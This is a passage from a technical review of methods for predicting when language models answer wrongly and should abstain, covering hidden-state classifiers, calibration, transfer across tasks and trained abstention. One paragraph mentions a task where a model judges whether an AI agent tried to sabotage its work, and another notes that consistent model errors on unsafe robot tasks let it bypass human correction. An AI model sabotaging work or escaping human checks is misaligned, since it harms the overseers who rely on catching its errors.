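Researchers disagree about how much factual knowledge a model's internal states contain beyond what appears in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) argue that models know more than they express. Servedio and colleagues (2025) found that internal states only weakly distinguish the correct response from a model's other samples. Xi and colleagues cite both and find that their results agree with those of Servedio and colleagues.

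The two positions don't directly conflict, because a comparison within questions requires at least one right answer among the samples. If a model had learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia but always answered "Sydney", the question would drop out of the test. The results of Xi and colleagues show that a linear classifier often can't tell right answers from wrong ones when the model gives both to the same question, but they don't rule out knowledge that never reaches the output.

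Separating right from wrong answers to the same question matters less for abstention than for choosing an answer, because a system can abstain by comparing questions and skipping those the model probably can't answer. Shi and colleagues tested the potential of this approach on 536 questions from an earlier collection. An ideal score based on whether Qwen3.5-9B had answered the same question correctly in four other attempts predicted whether the fifth was correct with an average within-dataset AUROC of 0.860. Agreement among five answers reached only 0.698, which leaves plenty of room to improve estimates of which questions the model can answer.

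Agreement among a model's answers can also be a misleading measure of its confidence. For 134 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the average score from Xi and colleagues' classifier was far above the agreement among answers. Qwen3-14B was right 77% of the time on these questions. Agreement underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on average, while the classifier overestimated it by 8. Different wordings of the right answer may have counted as disagreement.

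On the logic puzzles, by contrast, the early classifier did not measurably improve abstention once the baseline could use agreement among several finished answers. Its advantage there is that it doesn't require generating those answers.

### Which reasoning errors get through

The implications of a low score depend on whether another attempt might succeed or the problem is beyond the model. Subhnil and colleagues separated these cases by having the base model continue each wrong solution from many points, usually eight or sixteen times per point. They treated a solution as unrecoverable from a given point if at most 10% of the continuations from that point, and from each later point, reached the right answer. They counted an error as missed if the correctness classifier scored the finished solution at 0.5 or higher.

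| Type of wrong solution | Missed, 4 billion weights | Missed, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable from the start ("capability gap") | 72% | 80% |
| Became unrecoverable at one step | 71% | 81% |
| Recoverable throughout ("near miss") | 49% | 47% |

These miss rates are compatible with good calibration. Suppose 90 answers have a calibrated score of 0.8 and ten have a score of 0.4. The first group then contains 18 errors and the second contains six, so abstaining on scores below 0.5 misses 18 of the 24 errors.

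If the classifier mainly measures difficulty, it should catch unrecoverable problems most easily, so its misses on them are surprising. One reason may be that all the problems were hard, so they varied less in difficulty. Some problems labelled as beyond the model may also have only needed more reasoning, because the continuations stopped at 4,096 tokens while the original solutions could use about 16,000.

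In a system that retries low-scoring answers, the classifier catches about half of the near misses, which a retry might fix. But it scores most solutions to problems the model can't solve as probably right, so abstaining based on its scores protects least on the problems where retrying is also least likely to help.

Training the classifier differently may change which errors get through. Subhnil and colleagues trained another classifier on the same hidden states, using the success rates of the continuations as targets for wrong solutions. For the model with 8 billion weights, the original classifier gave a higher score to a solution ruined by one step than to a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the new one. The classifiers also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the new targets may not fully explain the difference. Still, a developer who cares more about one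 type of error may want to train the classifier to catch it instead of relying only on right-or-wrong labels.

### Comparison with recalibrated output scores

Output-based scores are often badly calibrated before any adjustment, so a fair comparison requires recalibrating them as well as the classifiers. Shi and colleagues applied Platt scaling to classifiers on Qwen3.5-9B's hidden states and to several output-based scores. The table includes the linear classifier, a small neural network and three of the output-based scores. Lower values are better in every column.

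| Score | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural network | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| "Computed confidence" | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |

After Platt scaling, the linear classifier had the best Brier score, but it led the best output-based score by only 0.003. Before scaling, it led that same score by 0.057, so nearly all of its original advantage came from better calibration, which Platt scaling can easily provide. After scaling, the classifier's ECE was still more than four times that of the output-based score. Its better Brier score despite worse calibration suggests that it separates right from wrong answers slightly better, but the lead is too small to justify much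 effort if the output-based score is already available.

The overall ECE can also understate the errors within each dataset. For output-based scores from three other models, calibration on mixed data reduced the overall ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. A service that handles only one kind of question would have the larger error.

Shi and colleagues also used the classifier to decide whether to accept the model's answer or a group of human raters' answer. This is like abstention with the raters as the fallback, except that the rule also uses their stated confidence. The combined system was more accurate than both the model and the raters on only two of the seven datasets with classifier scores. Identifying questions that the model is likely to get wrong is not enough if people are likely to get the same ones wrong.

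### Errors the model makes every time

Errors that a model makes consistently are hard to catch because they lack the usual signs of uncertainty. When Xi and colleagues shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-14B sometimes chose the same wrong answer in every order, and the classifier's average confidence score for those answers was still 0.67. The other confidence scores they tested averaged between 0.65 and 0.89.

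Sampling more answers doesn't help if they all repeat the same error. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, a model judges whether an AI agent tried to sabotage its work. Qwen3.5-9B gave five identical answers on 62% of these items, and agreement among the answers had an AUROC of only 0.560. A version of the model fine-tuned to estimate confidence from its reasoning and answer scored 0.665, but an ideal score with access to the results of other attempts reached 0.900.

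A correctness classifier can catch such errors only if the model's hidden states differ between wrong and right answers. If a model learned a false date from its training data, it may recall that date much as it recalls a true one. The classifier then gives both dates similar scores, and a threshold strict enough to withhold the false date would also withhold the true one.

A person or another source of evidence may catch errors that the model's own signals miss. On 12.7% of the 3,957 questions in the study by Shi and colleagues, groups of three human raters were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. The raters' errors correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than Claude Sonnet's errors did with Gemini's (0.60). But the raters may never be consulted if that decision depends on the model's confidence. When Claude Sonnet gave the same answer every time on unsafe household-robot tasks, a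 rule that compared the consistency of its answers with the agreement among raters missed 39 opportunities for people to correct the model.

When a system sends a question to a person, showing them the model's suggestions may undo much of the benefit. Without help, the rater groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues did not show that they assigned raters to the two conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the drop.

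## Do the probabilities hold when the questions or the model change?

A correctness classifier's probabilities apply to answers like those its developer used to fit and test it. Users may start asking harder questions, or bring a new kind of task in which the same activations no longer indicate a right answer. The developer may also replace the base model, which changes the activations. Some of the resulting errors in the probabilities take much less work to fix than others.

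### When only the share of right answers changes

Let $\pi$ be the share of right answers in the old data and $\pi'$ the share in the new data. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an answer with features $h$ is right in the old data are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{f(h\mid\text{right})}{f(h\mid\text{wrong})},$$

where $f$ is the density of the features among right or wrong answers. Suppose that right answers look the same to the classifier as before, that wrong answers do too, and that only their proportions have changed. The last fraction then stays the same, and the new probability $p'$ follows from the old one:

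$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}-\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The correction for balanced training is the special case $\pi=0.5$.

In the tests by Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B got 72.9% of TriviaQA questions right but only 6.6% of SimpleQA questions. The odds of a right answer therefore fall from 2.69 to 0.071, a factor of 38. Correcting a score for this drop means dividing its odds by 38. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 0.24, a probability of about 0.19. A score of 0.99 falls to 0.72. The correction doesn't change how the answers rank.

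The developer also has to know the new share of right answers. If seven of 100 graded answers are right, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 14%, so the corrected value of a 0.90 probability could be from 0.11 to 0.35.

The assumption behind the correction rarely holds, because harder questions usually produce different features. Suppose the base model answers 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones correctly, and a classifier gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.1. If the share of hard questions rises from 50% to 90%, the model's overall accuracy falls from 50% to 18%, but both scores are still correct. The correction would wrongly lower the score for easy questions from 0.9 to 0.66.

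Something similar happened on SimpleQA. If the classifier was calibrated on TriviaQA, its Brier score there implies that wrong answers scored about 0.30 on average and right ones about 0.89. If only the proportions of wrong and right answers had changed, the average score on SimpleQA would have been about 0.34. But with an accuracy of 0.066 and an ECE of 0.075, the actual average was at most 0.14. The classifier had already given the harder questions lower scores, so the full correction would have counted their difficulty twice. A developer should therefore compare the average score with the accuracy on some new graded answers before correcting anything.

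### Familiar and unfamiliar questions together

Users of many services ask some questions that resemble the model's training data and some that don't. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, ran what they believed was the first study of abstention in language processing under these conditions. They trained BERT, an early language model, on the dataset SQuAD to answer questions by marking a span of text in a passage. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, 40–48% on four of the other datasets, and 18% on the fifth.

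The same softmax confidence corresponded to different accuracy in the two halves. At a confidence of 0.6, about 80% of the answers to SQuAD questions were right, compared with about 45% of the answers to the other questions. A single threshold therefore let through too many answers to unfamiliar questions and withheld too many correct answers to familiar ones.

Kamath and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether each answer was correct, using only passage length, answer length and the five largest softmax probabilities. The experiment is therefore evidence about abstention under shift, but not about hidden states. In one version, half of the classifier's training data came from an unfamiliar dataset, always a different one from the dataset used in the test. The table gives averages over 20 pairs of datasets.

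| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

More than two thirds of the gain at 80% accuracy came from training a classifier at all, and the rest from showing it unfamiliar data. These coverages use the best threshold for each test set, so they measure how well each method ranks its answers, not whether a threshold chosen in advance would have achieved 80% accuracy.

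Softmax confidence ranked answers almost as well as the classifier when the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar. It did worse only when the two kinds were mixed and a single threshold applied to both. Part of the classifier's gain may come from using passage length to recognise the dataset, because passages differ greatly in length between datasets. Without passage length as an input, the classifier's coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%.

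Unfamiliar training data also helped most when it resembled the test data. TriviaQA and SearchQA both take their passages from web snippets, and training on either one helped with the other. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

### From one kind of task to another

For classifiers that read hidden states, the larger risk is that activations that indicate a right answer in one task don't do so in another. Orgad and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, the level expected by chance, but the classifiers rarely did better than a score computed from the base model's output values, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that use similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense.

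Even these results overstate the classifiers' performance, because Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7. That is reasonable for testing whether the hidden states contain any signal, but an abstention system that used a classifier with an AUROC of 0.3 would mostly withhold right answers and release wrong ones.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained one such classifier on each of seven datasets, using the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and compared the classifiers' weights. Classifiers for the factual sets TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions, while those for biology and mathematics mostly worked only on their own subject. The more similar two classifiers' weights were, the better each did on the other's task (correlation 0.59).

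The word "orthogonal" in the title is too strong for the main results. Azizian and colleagues apply it to cosines below 0.5, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. They also found that classifiers limited to a few activations used almost entirely different ones for different tasks. This evidence is weak too, because when two activations carry the same information, a classifier needs only one, and which one it uses may be down to chance.

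A more convincing experiment used graded answers from the target task to find the best combination of the directions from the six other tasks. This combination still performed worse than a classifier trained directly on the target task, so the six directions did not contain all the information needed to predict correctness on that task.

*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) found much the same pattern across 16 datasets. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the directions for predicting errors were close to orthogonal. A classifier trained on one dataset often had near-chance accuracy on others, although three sets of mathematical word problems were an exception. Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, so some of these classifiers may have ranked the new answers well but used the wrong threshold.

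This happened in several tests in Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), *No Answer Needed*. They read the model's hidden state at the end of the question, before it answered. The difference between the average hidden states for questions the model got right and wrong gave them a direction, and a new question's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction. They fitted the direction on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion weights and compared it with a logistic regression on a numerical summary of the question's text. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the six models.

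| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text-based classifier did slightly better on TriviaQA for most models, but its performance usually dropped more on new datasets. Testing only on familiar questions would therefore not show the advantage of using hidden states when the questions change. The direction failed on the multi-step word problems in GSM8K, but it ranked answers to simple sums well, so its failure does not extend to all arithmetic.

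The thresholds transferred much less reliably. For Ministral 8B, the TriviaQA direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on the city questions. But with a threshold chosen on TriviaQA, it classified only 50% of the answers correctly, compared with 77% for a direction and threshold fitted to city questions. The reported accuracies imply that right and wrong answers were weighted equally, so 50% is no better than chance. For Mistral 7B, accuracy on the same questions dropped much less, from 81% to 77%.

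Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the instructions asked for an answer. These questions lay near the low end of the direction, below those the model answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction therefore also measures confidence. That is plausible, but they had counted these replies as errors when fitting the direction, which partly explains why the questions lay so low. Counting them as errors may also have raised the AUROCs.

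### Why facts transfer to facts but not to word problems

A simple picture of the hidden states explains most of these results. Suppose that, in a given task, the wrong answers have an average hidden state $m$ and the right ones an average of $m+d$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$ then gives average log-odds of

$$w\cdot m+b\quad\text{(wrong)},\qquad w\cdot m+b+w\cdot d\quad\text{(right)}.$$

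If a new task has a different $d$, so that $w\cdot d$ is close to zero, the classifier can't tell right answers from wrong ones at any threshold. If only $m$ changes, every score shifts by the same amount in log-odds. For example, average log-odds of −2 for wrong answers and 2 for right ones might become 3 and 7, which correspond to scores of 0.95 and 0.999. The ranking is as good as before, but a threshold of 0.8 now releases nearly every answer.

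Shifts of the second kind should be common, because Azizian and colleagues found that hidden states group much more clearly by task than by correctness. Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA classifier had this problem on MATH-500, where it ranked the answers well but scored them far too low.

Factual questions probably share a direction because they draw on the same ability. Whether a question asks for a birth year or a country, the model's success depends largely on how well it has learned about the name in the question. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, the two highest-scoring were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. On a word problem, a model may know every term and still make a mistake in a later step, which a classifier based only on the question can't detect. Correctness on GSM8K was still partly predictable, since directions fitted to GSM8K itself classified 65–67% of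 its answers correctly.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit within question answering. A direction fitted to school science questions helped models choose answers on related subjects, but not on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Familiarity is a poor guide on that test because the model may have seen the false answer most often.

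Larger models may represent correctness more consistently. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained classifiers on factual statements and tested them on negated ones. The classifiers failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-weight model also transferred between more pairs of datasets than the other models did, but its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.499, about chance. Cohen and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from size among models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Size may therefore help a classifier transfer among factual statements but not to a different kind of task.

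### A new base model

A classifier that reads one model's hidden states cannot be used on another base model without retraining. The new model may have a different number of activations per layer, and even if the number is the same, there is no reason to expect the 200th activation to represent the same thing in both models. Fine-tuning the same model changes the activations less, but the developer still has to recheck the classifier.

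The alternative is a separate model that reads the question and answer as text, so its inputs keep their meaning when the base model changes. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that Mistral 7B could learn to predict LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B could. Classifiers that used general-purpose summaries of the text did about as well as those that used the base model's frozen hidden states. What these classifiers learned therefore had little to do with privileged access to the base model's knowledge.

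An old estimator may still be miscalibrated for a new model. Suppose an upgrade raises the accuracy from 60% to 80% and the assumption behind the base-rate correction holds. An answer with a score of 0.5 then has a 73% chance of being right, and a system with a threshold of 0.7 would withhold it needlessly. If the new model also makes different mistakes, the scores may put the answers in the wrong order as well. Kapoor and colleagues' method still needs graded answers from the model whose errors it predicts.

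### What happens to a guarantee

A limit on selective risk computed from graded answers applies only to the population of questions those answers came from. Suppose a system accepts answers with a softmax confidence of about 0.6 and behaves like the one in Kamath and colleagues' experiment. About 20% of its accepted answers to familiar questions would be wrong, as would about 55% of those to unfamiliar questions. If the accepted answers were split evenly between the two, the error rate would be about 37.5%. Grading more answers to familiar questions would only make the 20% estimate more precise.

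A developer who can limit the share of unfamiliar questions among the accepted answers can still state a worst case. With a certified risk of 3.4% on familiar questions and at most 10% of accepted answers from elsewhere, the overall risk is at most

$$0.9\times 0.034+0.1\times 1=13.1\%.$$

That is a weak promise, but it holds even if every unfamiliar answer is wrong.

Azizian and colleagues measured how well conformal thresholds work on a task the classifier has never seen. They trained the classifier on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, aiming to let through at most 30% of the wrong answers. "Meta-conformal" in the table is a stricter version designed for new tasks. The middle column gives the 80th percentile across tests, so a fifth of the tests had worse results.

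| Threshold | Wrong answers released, mean | Wrong answers released, 80th percentile | Right answers released, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Meta-conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The ordinary conformal threshold met the target on average but missed it badly on some tasks. The stricter version usually met it but withheld three quarters of the right answers. If the scores no longer rank right answers above wrong ones, a stricter threshold can't restore that ranking.

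Limiting the share of wrong answers released doesn't limit selective risk either. With the average rates for the conformal threshold, selective risk would be 10% for a base model that is right 80% of the time and 64% for one that is right 20% of the time, because the less accurate model gives many more wrong answers that could be released.

A threshold can also keep working when the inputs change. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first from up to 18 still frames and then from six. With the same threshold on stated confidence, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while the selective risk stayed at about 9%. The threshold kept the error rate stable, which is its purpose in abstention, but Ortiz treats the result as a failure because the median confidence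 remained at 0.9 with fewer frames. The evidence is thin, since 9% of about 160 accepted answers is compatible with a true risk anywhere from 5% to 14%.

### Repairing the classifier

The simplest fix is to keep the weights and refit the constant $b$ on newly graded answers, which corrects a uniform shift in the scores. Platt scaling also corrects their spread. Neither method helps if the scores no longer rank correct answers above incorrect ones, so the developer should check the AUROC on the new answers before using either.

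If the ranking has failed, the classifier needs new weights. Finding a usable direction can take few examples. Armstrong and colleagues needed 50 graded questions, each with its right and wrong options, and doubling that number did not improve the results. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 answers, and with 2,560 they matched the results from their full training set of about 48,500. Both methods compute a difference between averages, which gives a ranking but not probabilities. Calibrating the scores or certifying an error rate requires more graded answers.

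Training on several datasets may prevent some failures, but researchers disagree about how much it helps. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained classifiers on many diverse datasets and reported evidence that tasks share a representation of truthfulness. Azizian and colleagues found that training on six tasks still left a large performance gap on the seventh, and that a classifier with 16 small expert networks did no better. When they added the target task to the training mix, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on that task alone.

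These results are easier to reconcile if transfer depends on whether the collection includes something like the new task, as it did for Kamath and colleagues' web-snippet datasets. A broader collection is more likely to include a similar task, but it takes more work to grade and doesn't protect against a task that nobody thought of. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) supplemented the hidden states with features that depend less on the particular dataset, which improved transfer in most cases but not all.

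Kapoor and colleagues instead changed the features. They compared classifiers trained on the frozen last layer of six models with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's layers. A frozen-feature classifier trained on multiple-choice questions did not transfer well to questions without options. A LoRA version that also asked the model in words whether its answer was correct transferred well, and it outperformed even a frozen-feature classifier trained on questions without options. About 1,000 graded examples were almost as useful as 20,000.

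This is the strongest evidence in these studies for transfer to a new format, but the method needs much more computation than a small classifier. Each training run took about one to three GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one graphics card running for a day. The original model still writes the answers, so the system must run a second, adapted version to score them.

Developers must notice the problem before they can repair it, and they may not be able to detect it from the scores alone. None of these experiments tested monitoring in a live system, but the amount of grading needed is easy to estimate. Suppose a developer grades 200 released answers each week and investigates if nine or more are wrong. If the true selective risk is 2%, this causes a false alarm about one week in fifty. If the risk rises to 5%, the developer has about a two-in-three chance of detecting the change in the first week.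 If it rises to 20%, detection that week is almost certain.

The sample should be random rather than drawn from users' complaints, because users won't report errors they don't recognise. It should also include some withheld answers. If the base model improves or the questions get easier, the system may go on withholding hundreds of right answers a week, and checking only the released answers wouldn't reveal this.

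## Should abstention be decided outside the model or trained into it?

A correctness classifier keeps the decision to abstain outside the base model. A developer can instead train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it would probably get wrong. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs and found that this training helps mainly because the model also learns to answer better. A developer can get the same benefit by training for accuracy alone and keeping the abstention threshold outside the model.

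### How a model learns to say "I don't know"

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. The developer first has the model answer the training questions and grades its answers. Each example response then gives the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. After training, a response marked "unsure" counts as an abstention.

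*TruthRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. The model tries several responses to each question, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward $r_i$ with the other rewards for the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. An abstention always has a higher advantage than a wrong answer to the same question.

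Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *UCPO* that a fixed reward for abstaining can make models abstain too rarely or too often. When they gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error, Qwen3-8B almost never abstained on mathematics, while Llama-3.1-8B ended up abstaining on nearly every problem. Their method compares right and wrong answers only with each other, and sets the advantage of abstaining separately, based on how often the model was right, wrong or unsure on that question.

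Part of this criticism is mistaken. Suppose that four of eight responses are right, two are wrong and two abstain. The average reward is 0.625, so abstaining, which earns 0.5, has a negative advantage. Zeng and colleagues regard this as a penalty for honest doubt. But two thirds of the answers were right, so answering earns 0.67 on average and is the better choice under these rewards. UCPO would encourage abstention here, so its decisions no longer correspond to any fixed loss for errors and abstentions. Llama's behaviour was a real failure, however. Before training, it got 46% of the problems in one test set right, so it should have kept answering many of them.

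### Comparing at equal coverage

Training a model to abstain changes how often it answers, which makes the usual scores misleading. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers but also far fewer right ones. We can't tell from these figures which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

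A model trained to abstain has a single coverage and a single selective risk. An external threshold can be adjusted to give any coverage, so Zhang and colleagues chose one that matched the number of questions the trained model answered, then compared the error rates.

They also split the difference in risk into two parts. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $r_0$ the share that the starting model gets wrong, and $c$ the coverage. Suppose that training corrects $F$ wrong answers and spoils $B$ right ones, and that abstention removes $W$ answers that were wrong to begin with. The number of errors left is $Nr_0-(F-B)-W$. Dividing by the $cN$ answers given yields

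$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-\frac{F-B}{cN}-\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{W}{(1-c)N}.$$

The second term measures how much better the model answers. The last fraction is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong, so it measures how well the system chooses which questions to withhold.

For example, suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which it got wrong before. Among the other 70, training corrects five answers and spoils one, which leaves 12 errors, a risk of 17%. An external threshold that withheld the starting model's answers to the same 30 questions would leave 16 errors, a risk of 23%. Both methods abstain on the same questions, so the whole difference comes from the improved answers.

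The choice of questions to withhold matters more at low coverage, because its effect on risk is multiplied by $(1-c)/c$. At 20% coverage, raising the share of withheld answers that are wrong by one percentage point lowers the risk by four points, but at 90% coverage it lowers the risk by only about a tenth of a point.

The split is arithmetically exact, but it classifies every abstention by whether the starting model's answer was correct. If the starting model got a question wrong, and training taught it the right answer but it still abstained, the formula would count this as a good abstention. Nobody can check how often this happens, because the trained model gives no answer to grade.

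### Semantic entropy and other external scores

Zhang and colleagues first compared TruthRL with three external scores that need no graded answers. One was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For another, P(True), they asked the model whether its answer was true and compared the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False".

The third was semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary. The system samples ten more answers and groups two together if each implies the other. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the entropy is

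$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when ten answers all have the same meaning, 0.50 when they split 8–2 between two meanings, and 2.30 when all ten have different meanings. Lower entropy means higher confidence. Semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score, as does a classifier that reads only the question.

Semantic entropy takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate ten extra answers for every question. A second model may then have to make up to 90 comparisons, since ten answers form 45 pairs and each pair needs checking in both directions.

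The table gives averages over three models and three sets of factual questions, with every score matched to TruthRL's coverage.

| Method | Withheld questions that were wrong | Net gain from changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

TruthRL was far better than token probabilities at identifying which answers to withhold, but no better than semantic entropy. Its remaining advantage came from its answers, which improved in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

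### Training for accuracy, then setting a threshold

If trained abstention does better because training also improves the model's answers, an external threshold should do as well once the model has had similar training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then fitted a logistic regression to the trained model's last-layer hidden states. Middle layers usually work better, so a stronger classifier may have been possible.

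The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ) and PopQA, which asks about entities ranging from famous to obscure. The table shows selective risk in per cent, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Coverage differs between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

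| Abstention training | Its own risk | Classifier on the starting model | Classifier after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 25.9 |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0.5 | 28.1 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

The classifier on the accuracy-trained model had a mean risk 8.1 points below R-Tuning's, 9.4 below UCPO's and 1.5 below TruthRL's. R-Tuning and UCPO also did worse than a classifier on the starting model, which had no further training.

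UCPO may have done poorly because it ignores any question whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. It therefore never trains the model to abstain on questions it always gets wrong. Such questions are common in PopQA, where 61% of the answers from the UCPO-trained Qwen2.5 and 72% of those from the UCPO-trained Qwen3 were wrong. Zeng and colleagues developed the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and sampled eight responses per question rather than the five used here.

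The external classifier's lead over TruthRL is much less secure. The classifier had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, including all nine with the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, where its lead averaged 5.05 points. On the two instruction-tuned models, TruthRL had the lower risk in ten of 18 comparisons, and its mean risk was 0.30 points lower. The 27 comparisons also reuse the same nine accuracy-trained models, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Their results therefore support a tie on the instruction-tuned models and a clear advantage for the classifier on one reasoning model.

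Semantic entropy sometimes did better than the classifier. On PopQA, at R-Tuning's coverage, the accuracy-trained Qwen2.5 had a risk of 19.6% with semantic entropy and 26.0% with the classifier. On average, the two methods did about equally well before accuracy training, but after it the classifier's mean risk was between 1.1 and 3.0 points lower.

Accuracy training caused this change. It raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case but often weakened the model's own confidence signals. For Llama, the AUROC of token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy fell substantially on NQ and TriviaQA. The classifier largely kept its ability to rank answers because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the new hidden states. The accuracy gains usually outweighed the weaker signals, and AURC improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and score.

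A developer can also add a classifier to a model that already abstains. Zhang and colleagues tried this with TruthRL's version of Qwen3-8B. On NQ and PopQA, the combination sometimes had lower risk than the accuracy-trained model at low coverage, but it did worse near TruthRL's own coverage. A classifier can only withhold more answers, so it can't raise the coverage of a model that abstains too often.

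### Why the reward barely controls coverage

TruthRL's reward for abstaining should determine how cautious the model becomes. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, the cost formula for Chow's rule gives best thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Yet the coverage of Zhang and colleagues' three versions differed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. The table shows four of the nine.

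| Model and dataset | Coverage at reward −0.5 | At reward 0 | At reward 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | 51.7% | 50.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 79.1% | 78.1% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ | 74.2% | 77.5% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 38.2% | 43.4% | 45.5% |

The last row is the exception, and there the model answered more questions when abstaining paid better.

Stable coverage is weaker evidence of failure than the error rates, because even a perfect rule would answer almost the same questions under all three rewards if the model had less than a 25% or more than a 75% chance of being right on nearly every question. A model that applied a threshold of 0.75 to accurate probabilities would have a selective risk of at most 25%. With a reward of 0.5, TruthRL exceeded this limit in six of nine cases and reached 39% in one. The grader wrongly rejected about 8% of a sample of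 300 outputs, so the true excess is smaller, but probably not zero.

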